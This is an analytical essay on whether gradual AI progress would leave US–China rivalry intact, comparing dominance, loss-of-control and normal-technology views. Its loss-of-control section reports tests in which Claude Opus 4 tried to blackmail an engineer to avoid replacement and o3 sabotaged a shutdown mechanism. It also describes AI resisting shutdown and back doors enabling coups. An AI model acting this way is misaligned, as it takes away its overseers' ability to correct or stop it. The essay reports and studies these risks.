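# Does the pace of AI progress mean that superintelligence would matter little to geopolitics?

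## What is being claimed, and the terms it uses

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Companies in the United States and China are trying to build it, and strategists disagree about how it would affect relations between the great powers, especially those two. Much of the disagreement is about the pace of AI progress.

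In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's special adviser for AI and crypto, wrote on X that the leading AI models clustered around similar scores and that their makers kept overtaking one another. Some people had predicted instead that one model would improve itself rapidly and leave the rest behind. Sacks approvingly quoted the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who expected a balance of power rather than a single dominant AI. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces the post in full.

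Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had reached a very different conclusion a year earlier. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that those who have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". Others expect that nobody would wield such dominance, because superintelligence would escape its makers' control.

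### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. A company could give one such system the work of its accountants, programmers and lawyers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions of AGI, ranging from systems that do most economically valuable work to systems that change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Some people who say AGI has arrived and some who say it is decades away are using different definitions.

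Superintelligence is a much higher level of ability. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. A program that only plays chess would not qualify, even if it beat everyone. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon complains that definitions of this kind are placeholders, and asks instead what a superintelligence could not do. For example, he says it could not foresee an attack whose route the general chose by tossing a coin in private.

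Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff might take days or months, while a slow one might take years or decades. The Astral Codex Ten post *Most Technologies Aren't Races* describes an extreme case in which Americans go to bed with China six months ahead in AI and wake up to find that China has fusion power and starships.

The usual explanation of how a fast takeoff would happen is an intelligence explosion, in which progress accelerates because AI does the research that improves AI. This loop already exists in a mild form. Sarma and colleagues report that OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, as its first model "instrumental in creating itself". An explosion would require each round of improvement to come faster than the last.

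Lag is the time a follower needs to reach the level the leader has now. In a June 2026 interview that the Council on Foreign Relations published as *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"*, Sebastian Mallaby put China eight months behind the United States. By that estimate, Chinese developers would reach the American level of June 2026 in February 2027, when American developers would already have advanced further.

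Followers can shorten the lag by fast following, which means copying others' advances through published work, espionage, stolen models or distillation. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. For example, a developer might put a million questions to a rival's chatbot and train its own model to give the same answers.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology into everyday use across an economy, a government or an army. For example, Mallaby describes AI cameras that now inspect the undersides of bullet trains between Shanghai and Beijing, a job mechanics used to do by crawling beneath the carriages. Diffusion matters most for a general-purpose technology, one that changes many industries over decades. Electricity is the standard example. Research that Sarma and colleagues cite found that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after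 factories first adopted it.

A decisive strategic advantage, a phrase associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a lead in technology and other means large enough for one actor to dominate all others. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that the holder must be able to keep that position indefinitely. A state that could disable every rival's nuclear arsenal, and so dictate terms to the rest of the world, would have such an advantage. The obvious obstacle is a secure second strike, which is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has about 2 percent of China's population and a minuscule economy. Its nuclear forces still make it quite safe from invasion, provided that enough of them would survive a first strike.

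That leaves the names of the three main positions.

- On the dominance view, the first state to control superintelligence could overpower all others. Aschenbrenner holds it.
- On the loss-of-control view, superintelligence would escape human control, whichever state built it. An American system that resisted every attempt to switch it off would be as dangerous to Americans as a Chinese one.
- On the normal-technology view, advanced AI is a tool whose effects arrive at the speed of human and organizational change. A hospital with a superb diagnostic system still has to satisfy regulators and retrain its staff. The name comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which, in the summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), puts the transformation of economies and societies on a timescale of decades.

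In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) sort expert opinion in much the same way. They observe that believers in dominance and believers in loss of control largely agree about how fast and how far AI will advance, but disagree about whether the people who build a superintelligence could keep controlling it.

### From gradual progress to "no big deal"

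The argument that superintelligence would leave great-power rivalry much as it is goes like this:

1. AI progress is gradual. Each new system is somewhat better than the one before.
2. Rivals stay close behind the leader, through their own work or by fast following.
3. So no state ever has superintelligence while the others have nothing comparable.
4. So no state gains dominance.
5. So great-power competition keeps its present terms.

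Few writers set out all five steps. Sacks made the argument as far as the balance of power, and added that the race was "highly dynamic" and the picture could change. Astral Codex Ten comes closest to the whole chain. The post argues that every developed country now has electricity, cars and computers, whoever won the "races" for them, and that the overall balance of power did not change. It adds that a country two years behind in AI would have slightly worse AI, just as countries without the stealth bomber had slightly worse planes. The post makes an exception for a fast takeoff, but its author is sceptical of one as long as computing power is the limiting resource. It also criticises people who treat AI as just another technology when someone raises safety, but as a race America must win when someone proposes delay.

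Only the first two steps are direct claims about how AI is developing. The other three are conclusions, and each needs a premise that usually goes unstated. The third, that nobody has superintelligence alone, assumes that the lag between rivals is short compared with the time AI takes to go from ordinary to overwhelming. The fourth, that nobody dominates, assumes that a somewhat weaker AI is good enough for defence. The fifth assumes that superintelligence could change the terms of competition only by letting one state dominate. Someone could accept all the claims about gradual progress and still reject any of these premises.

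### What "pace" measures

People who call AI progress slow or fast may have any of four quantities in mind.

The speed of improvement is how much better the best systems get in a year. The leader's lead is how far ahead it is, measured in months or in the difference between what the two sides' systems can do. Fast progress doesn't imply a large lead, since rivals can improve at the same rate, and a leader that improves slowly can still stay ahead if nobody else has the chips. Sacks's evidence about clustering and leapfrogging mostly concerns the lead. He also took it to show that no rapid takeoff was under way, which is a further claim about speed. Speed can also affect the lead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) notes that a small initial lead grows proportionally larger if growth is faster than exponential.

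The level AI finally reaches is a separate question from its pace, since AI could improve quickly and then stall, or slowly reach a very high level. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman also separate this level from the lead in their *Foreign Affairs* article *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or stay "bounded and jagged", which might mean brilliant at mathematics and poor at judgment. They also ask whether breakthroughs are easy to copy, and whether China is racing for the frontier. The answers combine into eight possible worlds. In two of them, superintelligence is achievable and catching up with it is easy, so rivals can be close even when AI reaches a very high level.

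The last quantity is the speed at which capability becomes economic or military power. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is widely deployed and when it measurably affects productivity or national security. In a 2023 survey they cite, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Many forecasters have since moved their dates much earlier, so these years are out of date, but it is hard to explain a 69-year gap between being able to do the work and actually doing it by the wording of the questions alone.

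Fearon explains where such delays come from. Even if an AI has a brilliant idea for drone swarms, somebody still has to build the factories, and the army has to make thousands of decisions before it can fight with the drones. Software can spread much faster. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, and Sarma and colleagues warn that sufficiently capable systems might speed up their own deployment.

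Distinguishing these quantities makes sense of some positions that seem odd. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run OpenAI and Anthropic, predict dramatic progress within a few years, but Amadori and colleagues place some of the two men's essays among views in which AI automates most jobs and the familiar order of states and markets survives.

### What would count as "no big deal"

The conclusion is as slippery as the premise. It can mean any of these:

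- No state comes to dominate the others.
- Power shifts among states no more than it did with earlier general-purpose technologies.
- Nuclear deterrence still limits what one great power can force on another.
- Other strategic concerns, such as alliances, trade or Taiwan, keep their priority.

Suppose the United States and China reach superintelligence within weeks of each other, so neither dominates. Adam Segal points out in *The AI Balance of Power* that if advanced models can be used to develop AI, the gap between the AI powers and everyone else could widen until middle powers such as India, Japan and the European Union can never close it. For Japan or India, that would be a far bigger change than if every developed country soon acquired the technology.

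Deterrence can also hold while power shifts a great deal. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, imagine that the United States loses the race to AGI but keeps a working nuclear arsenal. It could still deter an invasion of its own territory, but it would be much weaker abroad. It could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, and the side with the stronger conventional forces generally wins conflicts of that sort.

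Fearon thinks deterrence would survive but still expects AGI to change what governments worry about. His main fear is that individuals and small groups would gain access to biological and chemical weapons and to the tools of mass subversion. Karl Mueller, writing in the same volume, adds that a leader who wrongly thinks a rival is about to neutralise their country's missiles may attack first. AI would then be a top concern for governments even though no state dominated and the missiles would have worked.

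The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whom Sarma and colleagues cite, argues that past technological revolutions shifted great-power competition in favor of whichever country spread the new technology most widely through its economy. If he is right, AI could be a normal technology, comparable to earlier ones, and still matter a great deal to strategists.

### The opposite inference

People who think that superintelligence would outweigh everything else also begin with the pace of progress. Once AI can do AI research, they argue, progress becomes so fast that a lead of a few months leaves one state with superintelligence and its rivals, for a time, with nothing comparable. If that state can turn its capability into weapons and defences before its rivals catch up, it can shut down their AI programmes and make its position permanent. Building superintelligence first would then take precedence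 over every other policy aim. Aschenbrenner, in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, finds it plausible that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, answer that dominance may require a substantial lead, which may be hard to establish.

Both inferences can fail. Even if fast progress would give the leader dominance, slow progress would not necessarily prevent it, because a state might also build up a decisive lead over twenty years. Showing that progress is fast also does not show that a superintelligent state could disarm a nuclear one. Both inferences assume that somebody remains in charge, but two rivals who are never more than a month apart could each build a system that neither can control. Rendall and colleagues argue that a close race makes this more likely, since it rewards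 whoever skimps on safety.

These questions call for different kinds of evidence. Testing whether progress is gradual means measuring what successive models can do and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Sarma and colleagues regard the second measure as the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains. Dated comparisons of American and Chinese models show whether rivals are close. Whether they will stay close also depends on their access to chips and on how well distillation and theft work. Benchmark scores can show how a lag in months translates into a gap in capability only when combined with a formal model.

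Whether a large gap would bring dominance depends on physics, engineering and nuclear strategy, including whether any sensor could find every submarine at once. Experience is little help because, as Fearon points out, nobody can rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions. The claim that competition would continue on its present terms draws on the history of earlier technologies, figures for how quickly firms and armies are adopting AI, and what governments do when they expect superintelligence soon. Evidence about control comes from experiments on how AI systems behave when their instructions and goals conflict.

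## The argument that superintelligence would decide great-power rivalry

Spelled out in full, the reasoning behind the dominance view goes like this:

1. AI takes over the research that improves AI, so progress speeds up.
2. Whoever gets there first pulls further ahead.
3. The leader puts its AI researchers to work on weapons, sensors, hacking and robot factories.
4. The leader becomes able to disarm its rivals cheaply, nuclear weapons included.
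5. It stops anyone from catching up, and its position becomes permanent.

Bostrom made the general argument in chapter 5 of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he asked whether a single AI project could end up dictating the future, according to Katja Grace's summary for an online reading group, *Superintelligence 7* (2014). Aschenbrenner applied this argument to the United States and China. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Hendrycks, the former Google head Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Wang call the end point a "strategic monopoly". They think a state might achieve one, but that trying to would be a terrible idea.

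### AI takes over AI research

Aschenbrenner argues in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that AI research is unusually easy to automate because the whole job happens on a computer. Researchers read papers, think up experiments, write the code, look at the results and start again, none of which requires a robot or a laboratory bench.

He estimated that by 2027 a leading company would have enough chips to run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers, and soon to run them at ten or more times human speed. A leading lab at the time had a few hundred researchers. Better algorithms had been making AI roughly three times more efficient each year, and he thought the automated workforce could fit a decade of such gains, a 100,000-fold improvement, into one year. He compared this to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, or from a preschooler to a smart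 high-school student, except that it would start from systems already as good as expert researchers.

Aschenbrenner estimates that a million times more research effort would produce only ten times the progress, because the AI researchers would have to share the same chips for their experiments. He expects them to use the chips better than people do, and colleagues at AI labs told him that avoiding bugs and pointless experiments would cut the computing needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. He also concedes that the last tenth of a researcher's job might be hard to automate, which could delay superintelligence by a year or two.

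His answer to the worry that ideas get harder to find is weaker. He estimates that algorithms improved 100-fold in four years while the research effort at a leading lab grew perhaps tenfold. If so, each round of improvement would add more than enough research capacity to produce the next. But the labs' computing power also grew enormously over those years, and he attributes none of the progress to it.

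Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill are less sure in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They estimate about a 50 percent chance that software improvements alone would keep accelerating once AI does all the research. The chance rises to about 75 percent if AI also designs the chips, and to about 90 percent if robots build the chip factories too. All three figures leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles. The versions more likely to keep accelerating are also slower, since training a new model takes about three months and building a new chip factory takes years. They think a takeoff in minutes, hours or days, which Bostrom discussed, is now very unlikely.

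An intelligence explosion that took months or years would still be very fast by the standards of defence ministries. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace, copied 10,000 times. If all those copies sped progress up only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year.

### The leader pulls ahead

Bostrom's case for dominance depends on the gap between the best project and the next best. Grace reports that in the historical examples he looked at, the leader was a few months to a few years ahead. He argued that a gap of that size could be enough for dominance even if the second project began its own takeoff before the first had finished. If a takeoff lasted a year and most of the gains came in the last two months, a follower three months behind would still be progressing slowly when the leader reached superintelligence.

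The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected, in a guest note to Grace's summary, that new technologies usually spread. A small group with better tools still does less research than the rest of the world, and it normally makes more money by selling its technology than by hoarding it. To outcompete everyone else, a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity, which he considered unlikely. This is a good reason to doubt that a start-up will take over the world, but it applies less to a superpower, which starts with a much larger share of the world's resources and would need a much smaller jump.

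Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* scenario, replied that a project can pull ahead without out-researching the rest of the world combined. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes a simple model in which every project can use its own discoveries plus whatever the others publish. Suppose the leader makes 12 discoveries a year and keeps them all secret, while each of nine rivals makes 10 and publishes half. After a year the rivals have made 90 discoveries in total, but each can use only the 45 published ones and its own five secrets, or 50. The leader can use the same 45 plus its own 12, or 57. If discoveries also make further discoveries easier, the gap grows faster.

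Kokotajlo then takes up Christiano's own forecast that AI would bring something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. At ten times the speed, a three-year lead would equal 30 years of industrial-era progress, and at a hundred times, a lead of about four months would be enough. Kokotajlo thinks that a great power 30 years ahead of the others during the industrial era could have conquered the world, and he gives at least a 30 percent chance that one AI project will gain a comparable advantage. He offers this as an argument from analogy and says he is no historian.

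The model depends on secrecy. Kokotajlo assumes that leaks and spying would continue at roughly their present rate while research sped up, because companies and governments would still be staffed by ordinary people. He notes that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. But building a bomb requires reactors and fissile material, whereas a thief who copied a finished AI would need only enough chips to run it.

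Aschenbrenner wrote in *Situational Awareness* that security at American labs was so poor that China could easily infiltrate them. If China stole an automated AI researcher, he argued, it could start its own intelligence explosion and perhaps finish first by being less careful. He was calling for better security, but his account also supports his critics, because it implies that an American lead in AI research would not compound unless the labs could keep their secrets.

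The dominance view also depends on the leader keeping its best systems to itself. Grace points out that an AI could outperform all of humanity and still give nobody a decisive strategic advantage if its maker had sold it to thousands of customers with different aims. A government could insist that the leader not sell its best systems, at some cost in revenue.

### From better AI to better weapons

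The country that leads in AI would next have to turn its lead into military power. Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists and engineers to make a century of military progress in less than ten years. A lead of one to three years could then be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological edge over Iraq in 1991. He considers robotics mainly a software problem, so he expects AI to solve it after a delay of a few years at most. Robot factories could then produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. The leading country's economy might grow by tens of percent a year and dwarf all others within a decade.

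He grants that nobody knows where the limits of science lie or how much friction would slow this down, but he replies that a decisive advantage doesn't require godlike technology. That's fair, but factories, test ranges and supply chains would still take time to build, and a lead of a few months would end before they produced much. For a short lead, he relies mostly on weapons that need little industry, especially hacking that shuts down a rival's armed forces.

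Jim Mitre of RAND described a similar possibility to the US Senate in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), testimony that draws on a paper he wrote with his colleague Joel Predd. He asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as today's top 1 percent. The first of his five problems is the sudden appearance of a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so thorough that the victim cannot launch one in return. NSI's summary of a later talk by Mitre (2025), published under the same title, gives tools that accurately predict how complex situations will turn out as another example.

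Mitre says only that AGI might produce such a weapon. A country whose hackers are out of action may still have missiles, so it helps to separate two levels of military advantage, as Hendrycks and colleagues do. The first, "subnuclear dominance", would let a state subdue its adversaries in most respects while their nuclear deterrents still worked. A cyberweapon that wrecked a country's power and water systems could give a state this advantage, and a new generation of drones might too. The second, a strategic monopoly, would require defeating the nuclear deterrent as well.

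### Disarming a nuclear rival

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably let a country neutralize its enemy's nuclear forces. In his scenario, better sensors would find the quietest submarines and the mobile missile launchers. Millions of mouse-sized drones would cross the border, locate the enemy's nuclear forces and sabotage them. Robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each missile that the enemy might still launch.

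Hendrycks and colleagues give a similar list and add a "fog of war machine", an AI that generates elaborate deceptions so that an adversary cannot tell what is happening. They also note that the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American effort to build a shield against Soviet missiles, cost a great deal and never produced an impermeable defence.

Both works list methods that might succeed. But an attack on a nuclear power has to be nearly perfect, and neither work shows how these methods would combine into an attack that left the target unable to retaliate.

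A state with a very large advantage might still be unable to get what it wanted. In *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, all of which he counts as failures against much weaker opponents. He also cites North Sentinel, a small island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have Stone Age tools and have violently repelled every attempt at contact. No industrial country has managed to impose its way of life on them by means it would consider morally acceptable.

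The post admits that nobody has much to gain from North Sentinel. The examples also concern ruling or changing a foreign society, which is harder than destroying its missiles or data centres, so they count most against the claim that a winner could make other countries live by its values. The phrase "acceptable moral cost" is also an important qualification, because a government that didn't mind killing millions of people would have more options.

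Mateusz also doubts that the United States would use such an advantage. It did not launch a nuclear strike on Moscow in the 1950s to keep its lead, or attack Pyongyang in the early 2000s. He argues that if an American president would be equally reluctant to attack China, there is little point in racing for the ability to do so. This seems right about an open attack. A covert operation to disable Chinese AI projects would be easier to order, but Mateusz thinks it would be much harder to carry out than people imagine. The Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme took years of preparation, and China has many more skilled engineers than Iran.

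### Making it permanent

A state that could disarm everyone else could also forbid them to build advanced AI, and enforce the ban by threats or by force. Amadori and colleagues describe this as the move that makes a temporary lead permanent. Bostrom calls the result a singleton, a single decision-making body at the top of the world order. He treated having a decisive advantage and using it to form a singleton as separate questions, and thought a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use the advantage that way.

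Aschenbrenner worries most about a dictatorship building superintelligence first. Past dictators had to fear coups and revolts because soldiers and police officers can change sides. Robots that always obeyed the dictator would remove that check, and AI could monitor every citizen for disloyalty. He would like a coalition of democracies to get superintelligence first, then offer China a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference if it accepts rules against the spread of superintelligence.

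Winning the race to superintelligence would not guarantee stability at home, however. Amadori and colleagues warn of "snap coups", in which whoever controls the AI uses it against the government. An engineer might hide a back door in the system before anyone else can inspect it. If the coup succeeded, its leader would rule both the winning country and the rest of the world.

### If nobody stays in control

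Everything so far takes for granted that superintelligence does what its owners want. People who hold the loss-of-control view reject that assumption.

Amadori and colleagues call this the "extinction doctrine", though it includes futures in which people survive but hold no power. The main worry is that companies will build superintelligence before they solve the alignment problem, the problem of getting an AI to act according to its operators' goals. An AI could achieve almost any goal more easily with more energy and computers, and couldn't achieve it if switched off. A superintelligence with the wrong goal would therefore have reason to take resources and resist shutdown, and it would be better at planning than the people trying to stop it.

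People could also lose control of AI without any rebellion. An army that let AI make its decisions would react faster than one that waited for a general, so every army would be under pressure to do the same. Hendrycks and colleagues describe this as a series of sensible decisions, each saving time or money, until people no longer know how to run things themselves and depend too much on the machines to turn them off.

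The experimental evidence in Amadori and colleagues comes from contrived tests on systems much weaker than a superintelligence. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 often tried to blackmail an engineer who was about to replace it, and OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down. These tests show that such behaviour can occur, but not how a superintelligence would behave or how good control methods will be by then. Experts also disagree about the danger. Amadori and colleagues list estimates of the chance of human extinction or a similar catastrophe from Yann LeCun (zero), Geoffrey Hinton (about 50 percent) and Eliezer Yudkowsky (more than 95 percent). All three are prominent AI researchers, and LeCun and Hinton have won the Turing Award.

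On this view, superintelligence is still the most important strategic problem a government has. The United States and China would each depend for their security on how careful the other's engineers were. Neither a lead nor a balance of power would protect them. Whether China is three months or two years behind would matter mainly because it would affect how much time the leading country could spend on safety.

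Fear of a rival's dominance could also make loss of control more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues think a state that let AI research run itself at full speed would lose control by default. But they worry that officials might accept a risk of ten percent or more if the alternative was to let a rival win. By comparison, before the first nuclear test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Because states would fear both a rival's dominance and a disaster, Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects.

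Many people hold some version of both views. Aschenbrenner, the clearest example of a believer in dominance in Amadori and colleagues' taxonomy, has also written that superintelligences might one day conspire to cut humans out. The two camps differ mostly in how likely they think alignment is to be solved, and how soon. The taxonomy's third view, the "replacement doctrine", overlaps with the normal-technology view. Its supporters expect AI to take over human tasks without making any state dominant or causing human extinction. Most expect slower progress, and many doubt that current methods will ever produce AGI.

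### What needs a fast takeoff

A lead of a few months could be decisive only if takeoff were fast, but a longer lead could matter even without a fast takeoff. Hendrycks and colleagues think automated research could let a state outpace its rivals even if the improvements never became explosive. Kokotajlo's argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump either, although it requires progress many times faster than today's.

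Whether superintelligence could find every submarine depends on physics and on how capable AI eventually becomes, not on whether it takes six months or 20 years to get there. Speed matters here only because the leader would have to build and use its sensors before its rivals developed countermeasures. Humans could lose control of AI even if no country had a lead and takeoff was slow, though a fast takeoff would leave less time to notice and fix mistakes.

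Davidson and colleagues expect a software explosion to be the most sudden kind and to concentrate power in one country, probably the United States, or even in one company. But better software does not by itself produce a billion drones. An explosion that included robots and chip factories would supply the industry to build them, but it would be slower and would involve many more countries, possibly including China and the Gulf states. The dominance view is most plausible if a software explosion comes first and is big enough to speed up everything that follows, or if hacking alone can disarm a rival.

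Disarming a nuclear state is the weakest step in the argument, because it would have to succeed almost completely. Automated research could fall well short of Aschenbrenner's numbers and still transform the AI industry, and a new weapon can be useful without being decisive. But if a disarming strike missed two submarines, the attacker could lose several cities. The leading state would also have to know in advance that the strike would work, and be willing to order it. The next weakest step is keeping the lead, because rivals could steal the technology.

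Mateusz separates four further assumptions that advocates of racing tend to treat as one. The first is that AI could give a superpower a decisive advantage. The second is that it would be good for the United States to have that advantage. The third is that the United States could get it soon enough to justify the investment, and the fourth is that racing remains the best policy once China reacts. Someone could accept the first two and reject the others. Mateusz mainly doubts the third, because nobody knows what self-improving AI would need or where it would level off. He adds that an AI might be able to wreck civilization but not to give either side a reliable victory.

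The second problem in Mitre's testimony is a systemic shift, which could happen even if nuclear deterrence held. AGI might change the basic terms of military competition, for example by favouring forces that hide over forces that search, or large numbers of cheap weapons over a few precise ones. Mitre says that, historically, adopting a new military technology well has mattered more than inventing it first. A country could therefore build superintelligence first and still lose ground to a rival that reorganized its army around the technology sooner.

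His other three problems are non-experts who learn to make weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act as independent agents, and instability caused by the race itself. According to NSI, he warned that progress on one problem could make others worse, so governments may not be able to work on all five at once. For instance, a crash programme to get the wonder weapon first might convince a rival that it had to attack before the programme succeeded.

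## The argument that advanced AI is an ordinary technology

The dominance argument assumes that a more capable AI soon makes its owner more powerful. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor think this would be a long, slow process. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they argue that AI could become far more advanced than it is today and still take decades to transform economies and societies.

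Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, which is an odd word because their examples of normal technologies include electricity and the internet. In a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Yascha Mounk objected that something on the scale of electricity still feels pretty abnormal. That seems right, but the claim is about speed and control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the effects of AI to come slowly enough for people to shape them, and they think people can keep AI as a tool. Someone could accept all of this and still expect AI to change the world as much as electricity did.

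### Methods, applications and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI progress into stages that proceed at different speeds. Researchers first invent methods, such as large language models. Companies then turn the methods into applications, for example a program that drafts contracts. Finally, people and organizations adopt the applications and change how they work. Most of the benefits and harms come at this last stage, so a sudden advance in methods need not have sudden effects.

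Each stage has its own speed limits, and the limits on how fast methods improve are the least convincing. The number of AI papers doubles in under two years, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that researchers tend to cluster around popular ideas. The field neglected neural networks for decades, and one design, the transformer, has dominated for most of the past ten years. They also cite a study of over a billion citations that found it is harder for new ideas to break through in fields that publish more. These limits do not rule out rapid progress within the dominant design, and Narayanan and Kapoor say the rest of their argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast.

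The limits on applications are stronger. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed only hours of play against itself to master chess. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better cars gather better data, but that loop took more than two decades because each round had to be safe enough for real roads. Much useful knowledge is also unwritten, so an AI would have to learn it inside each organization. Other knowledge comes only from experiments on people, such as drug trials, and societies won't let anyone run those a thousand times faster.

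Adoption is slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques. They describe a tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One input was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tool had partly learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already noticed.

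If advanced AI is an ordinary technology, test scores are a poor guide to national power. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the American bar exam, but that is weak evidence that it could run a lawsuit. Sacks took clustered scores as evidence of a balance of power, but those scores measure AI methods rather than how much a country gains from using them. Two countries with equal scores could benefit very differently from AI, and a country with slightly worse models could benefit more.

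### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment. An AI's capability is what it can do when given a task and the means to carry it out. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they argue that power need not increase too, because people decide what an AI is allowed to change. A bank can let an AI propose transfers without giving it the authority to make them. Other controls include audits, monitoring and circuit breakers that stop a system when it behaves strangely.

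Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent AI from gaining power than rely on giving it the right goals. People who fear superintelligence usually put their hopes in the right goals because they expect a sufficiently capable AI to gain power whatever its makers do. Narayanan and Kapoor think the main defences against both misuse and AI with the wrong goals must be outside the model, such as email filters and better-secured infrastructure. A model asked to write a persuasive email, for example, lacks the context to distinguish marketing from a scam, and they doubt that better alignment will fix this.

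They also think the usual concept of "superintelligence" is incoherent, because intelligence is not a single quantity by which mice, people and machines can be ranked. People have also always extended their abilities with tools. Modern humans, who can alter the planet's climate, would look superintelligent to their distant ancestors, though human biology has barely changed. They therefore argue that an AI should be compared with people who are using AI, and they see no useful sense in which the AI alone would be more intelligent.

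Chess is an exception, since a grandmaster working with a chess program can hardly do better than play whatever the program suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this to speed and think few real-world tasks are like chess in this way. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting elections, because chance limits how accurate forecasts can be and the best teams are already close to that limit. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

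Even if all this is correct, it does little to reassure a government that is behind. Great-power rivalry is a contest between two groups of people who both have AI, so if American planners with a better system consistently outperformed Chinese planners with a worse one, China would have a problem whether or not anyone called the American system superintelligent. The distinction between capability and power is more useful here. It explains why good weapon designs are not an arsenal and why a lead of a few months might end before the leader could use it, but it gives no reason to think that a lead of twenty years would be harmless.

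### Arms races without armies

Narayanan and Kapoor use "arms race" to mean that competitors deploy increasingly powerful AI with too little oversight. They treat this as an old problem. American steamboat companies and meatpackers once competed by neglecting safety, until regulation made them bear the costs. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo came out ahead, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence.

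"AI as Normal Technology" argues that there is no straightforward reason to expect countries to race to deploy AI carelessly, because a country that does so suffers most of the accidents itself. The paper compares AI to nuclear power. States raced to build nuclear weapons but not reactors, and fear of local accidents held the reactor industry back. The paper acknowledges that a government in a great-power conflict might accept accidents at home to help its AI industry win abroad, but reports no sign of this as of 2025.

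Narayanan and Kapoor's essay leaves out military AI, which they say involves secret capabilities and unusual dynamics that would need a separate analysis. That is reasonable for an essay about society and the economy, but it means the essay alone cannot show that superintelligence would leave great-power competition unchanged, since much of that competition is military.

In *The Path of Most Resistance*, Erin Dumbacher (2025) tries to extend the idea to international security, arguing that AGI would add to the existing security landscape and probably follow the path of earlier innovations that were not themselves physical weapons. This argument relies on an analogy with those innovations, but the dominance view holds that AGI would be unlike them.

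The original essay leaves room for AI to shift the balance of power, since it cites Jeffrey Ding's work on the advantage countries gain by spreading new technologies widely.

### The reply from the AI 2027 team

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, argues against Narayanan and Kapoor's essay thesis by thesis in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). Its members expect AI to start improving itself within a few years and to become capable enough to overcome most of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

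The group replies that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious users, while the boldest will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital may need years to approve a sepsis tool, but its doctors can already consult a chatbot without asking permission. The group cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In a September 2025 post in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor answered with a survey by the American Medical Association. Most doctors did use AI, but much of that use was for chores such as transcribing notes. Only about 12 percent used it for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent a year earlier.

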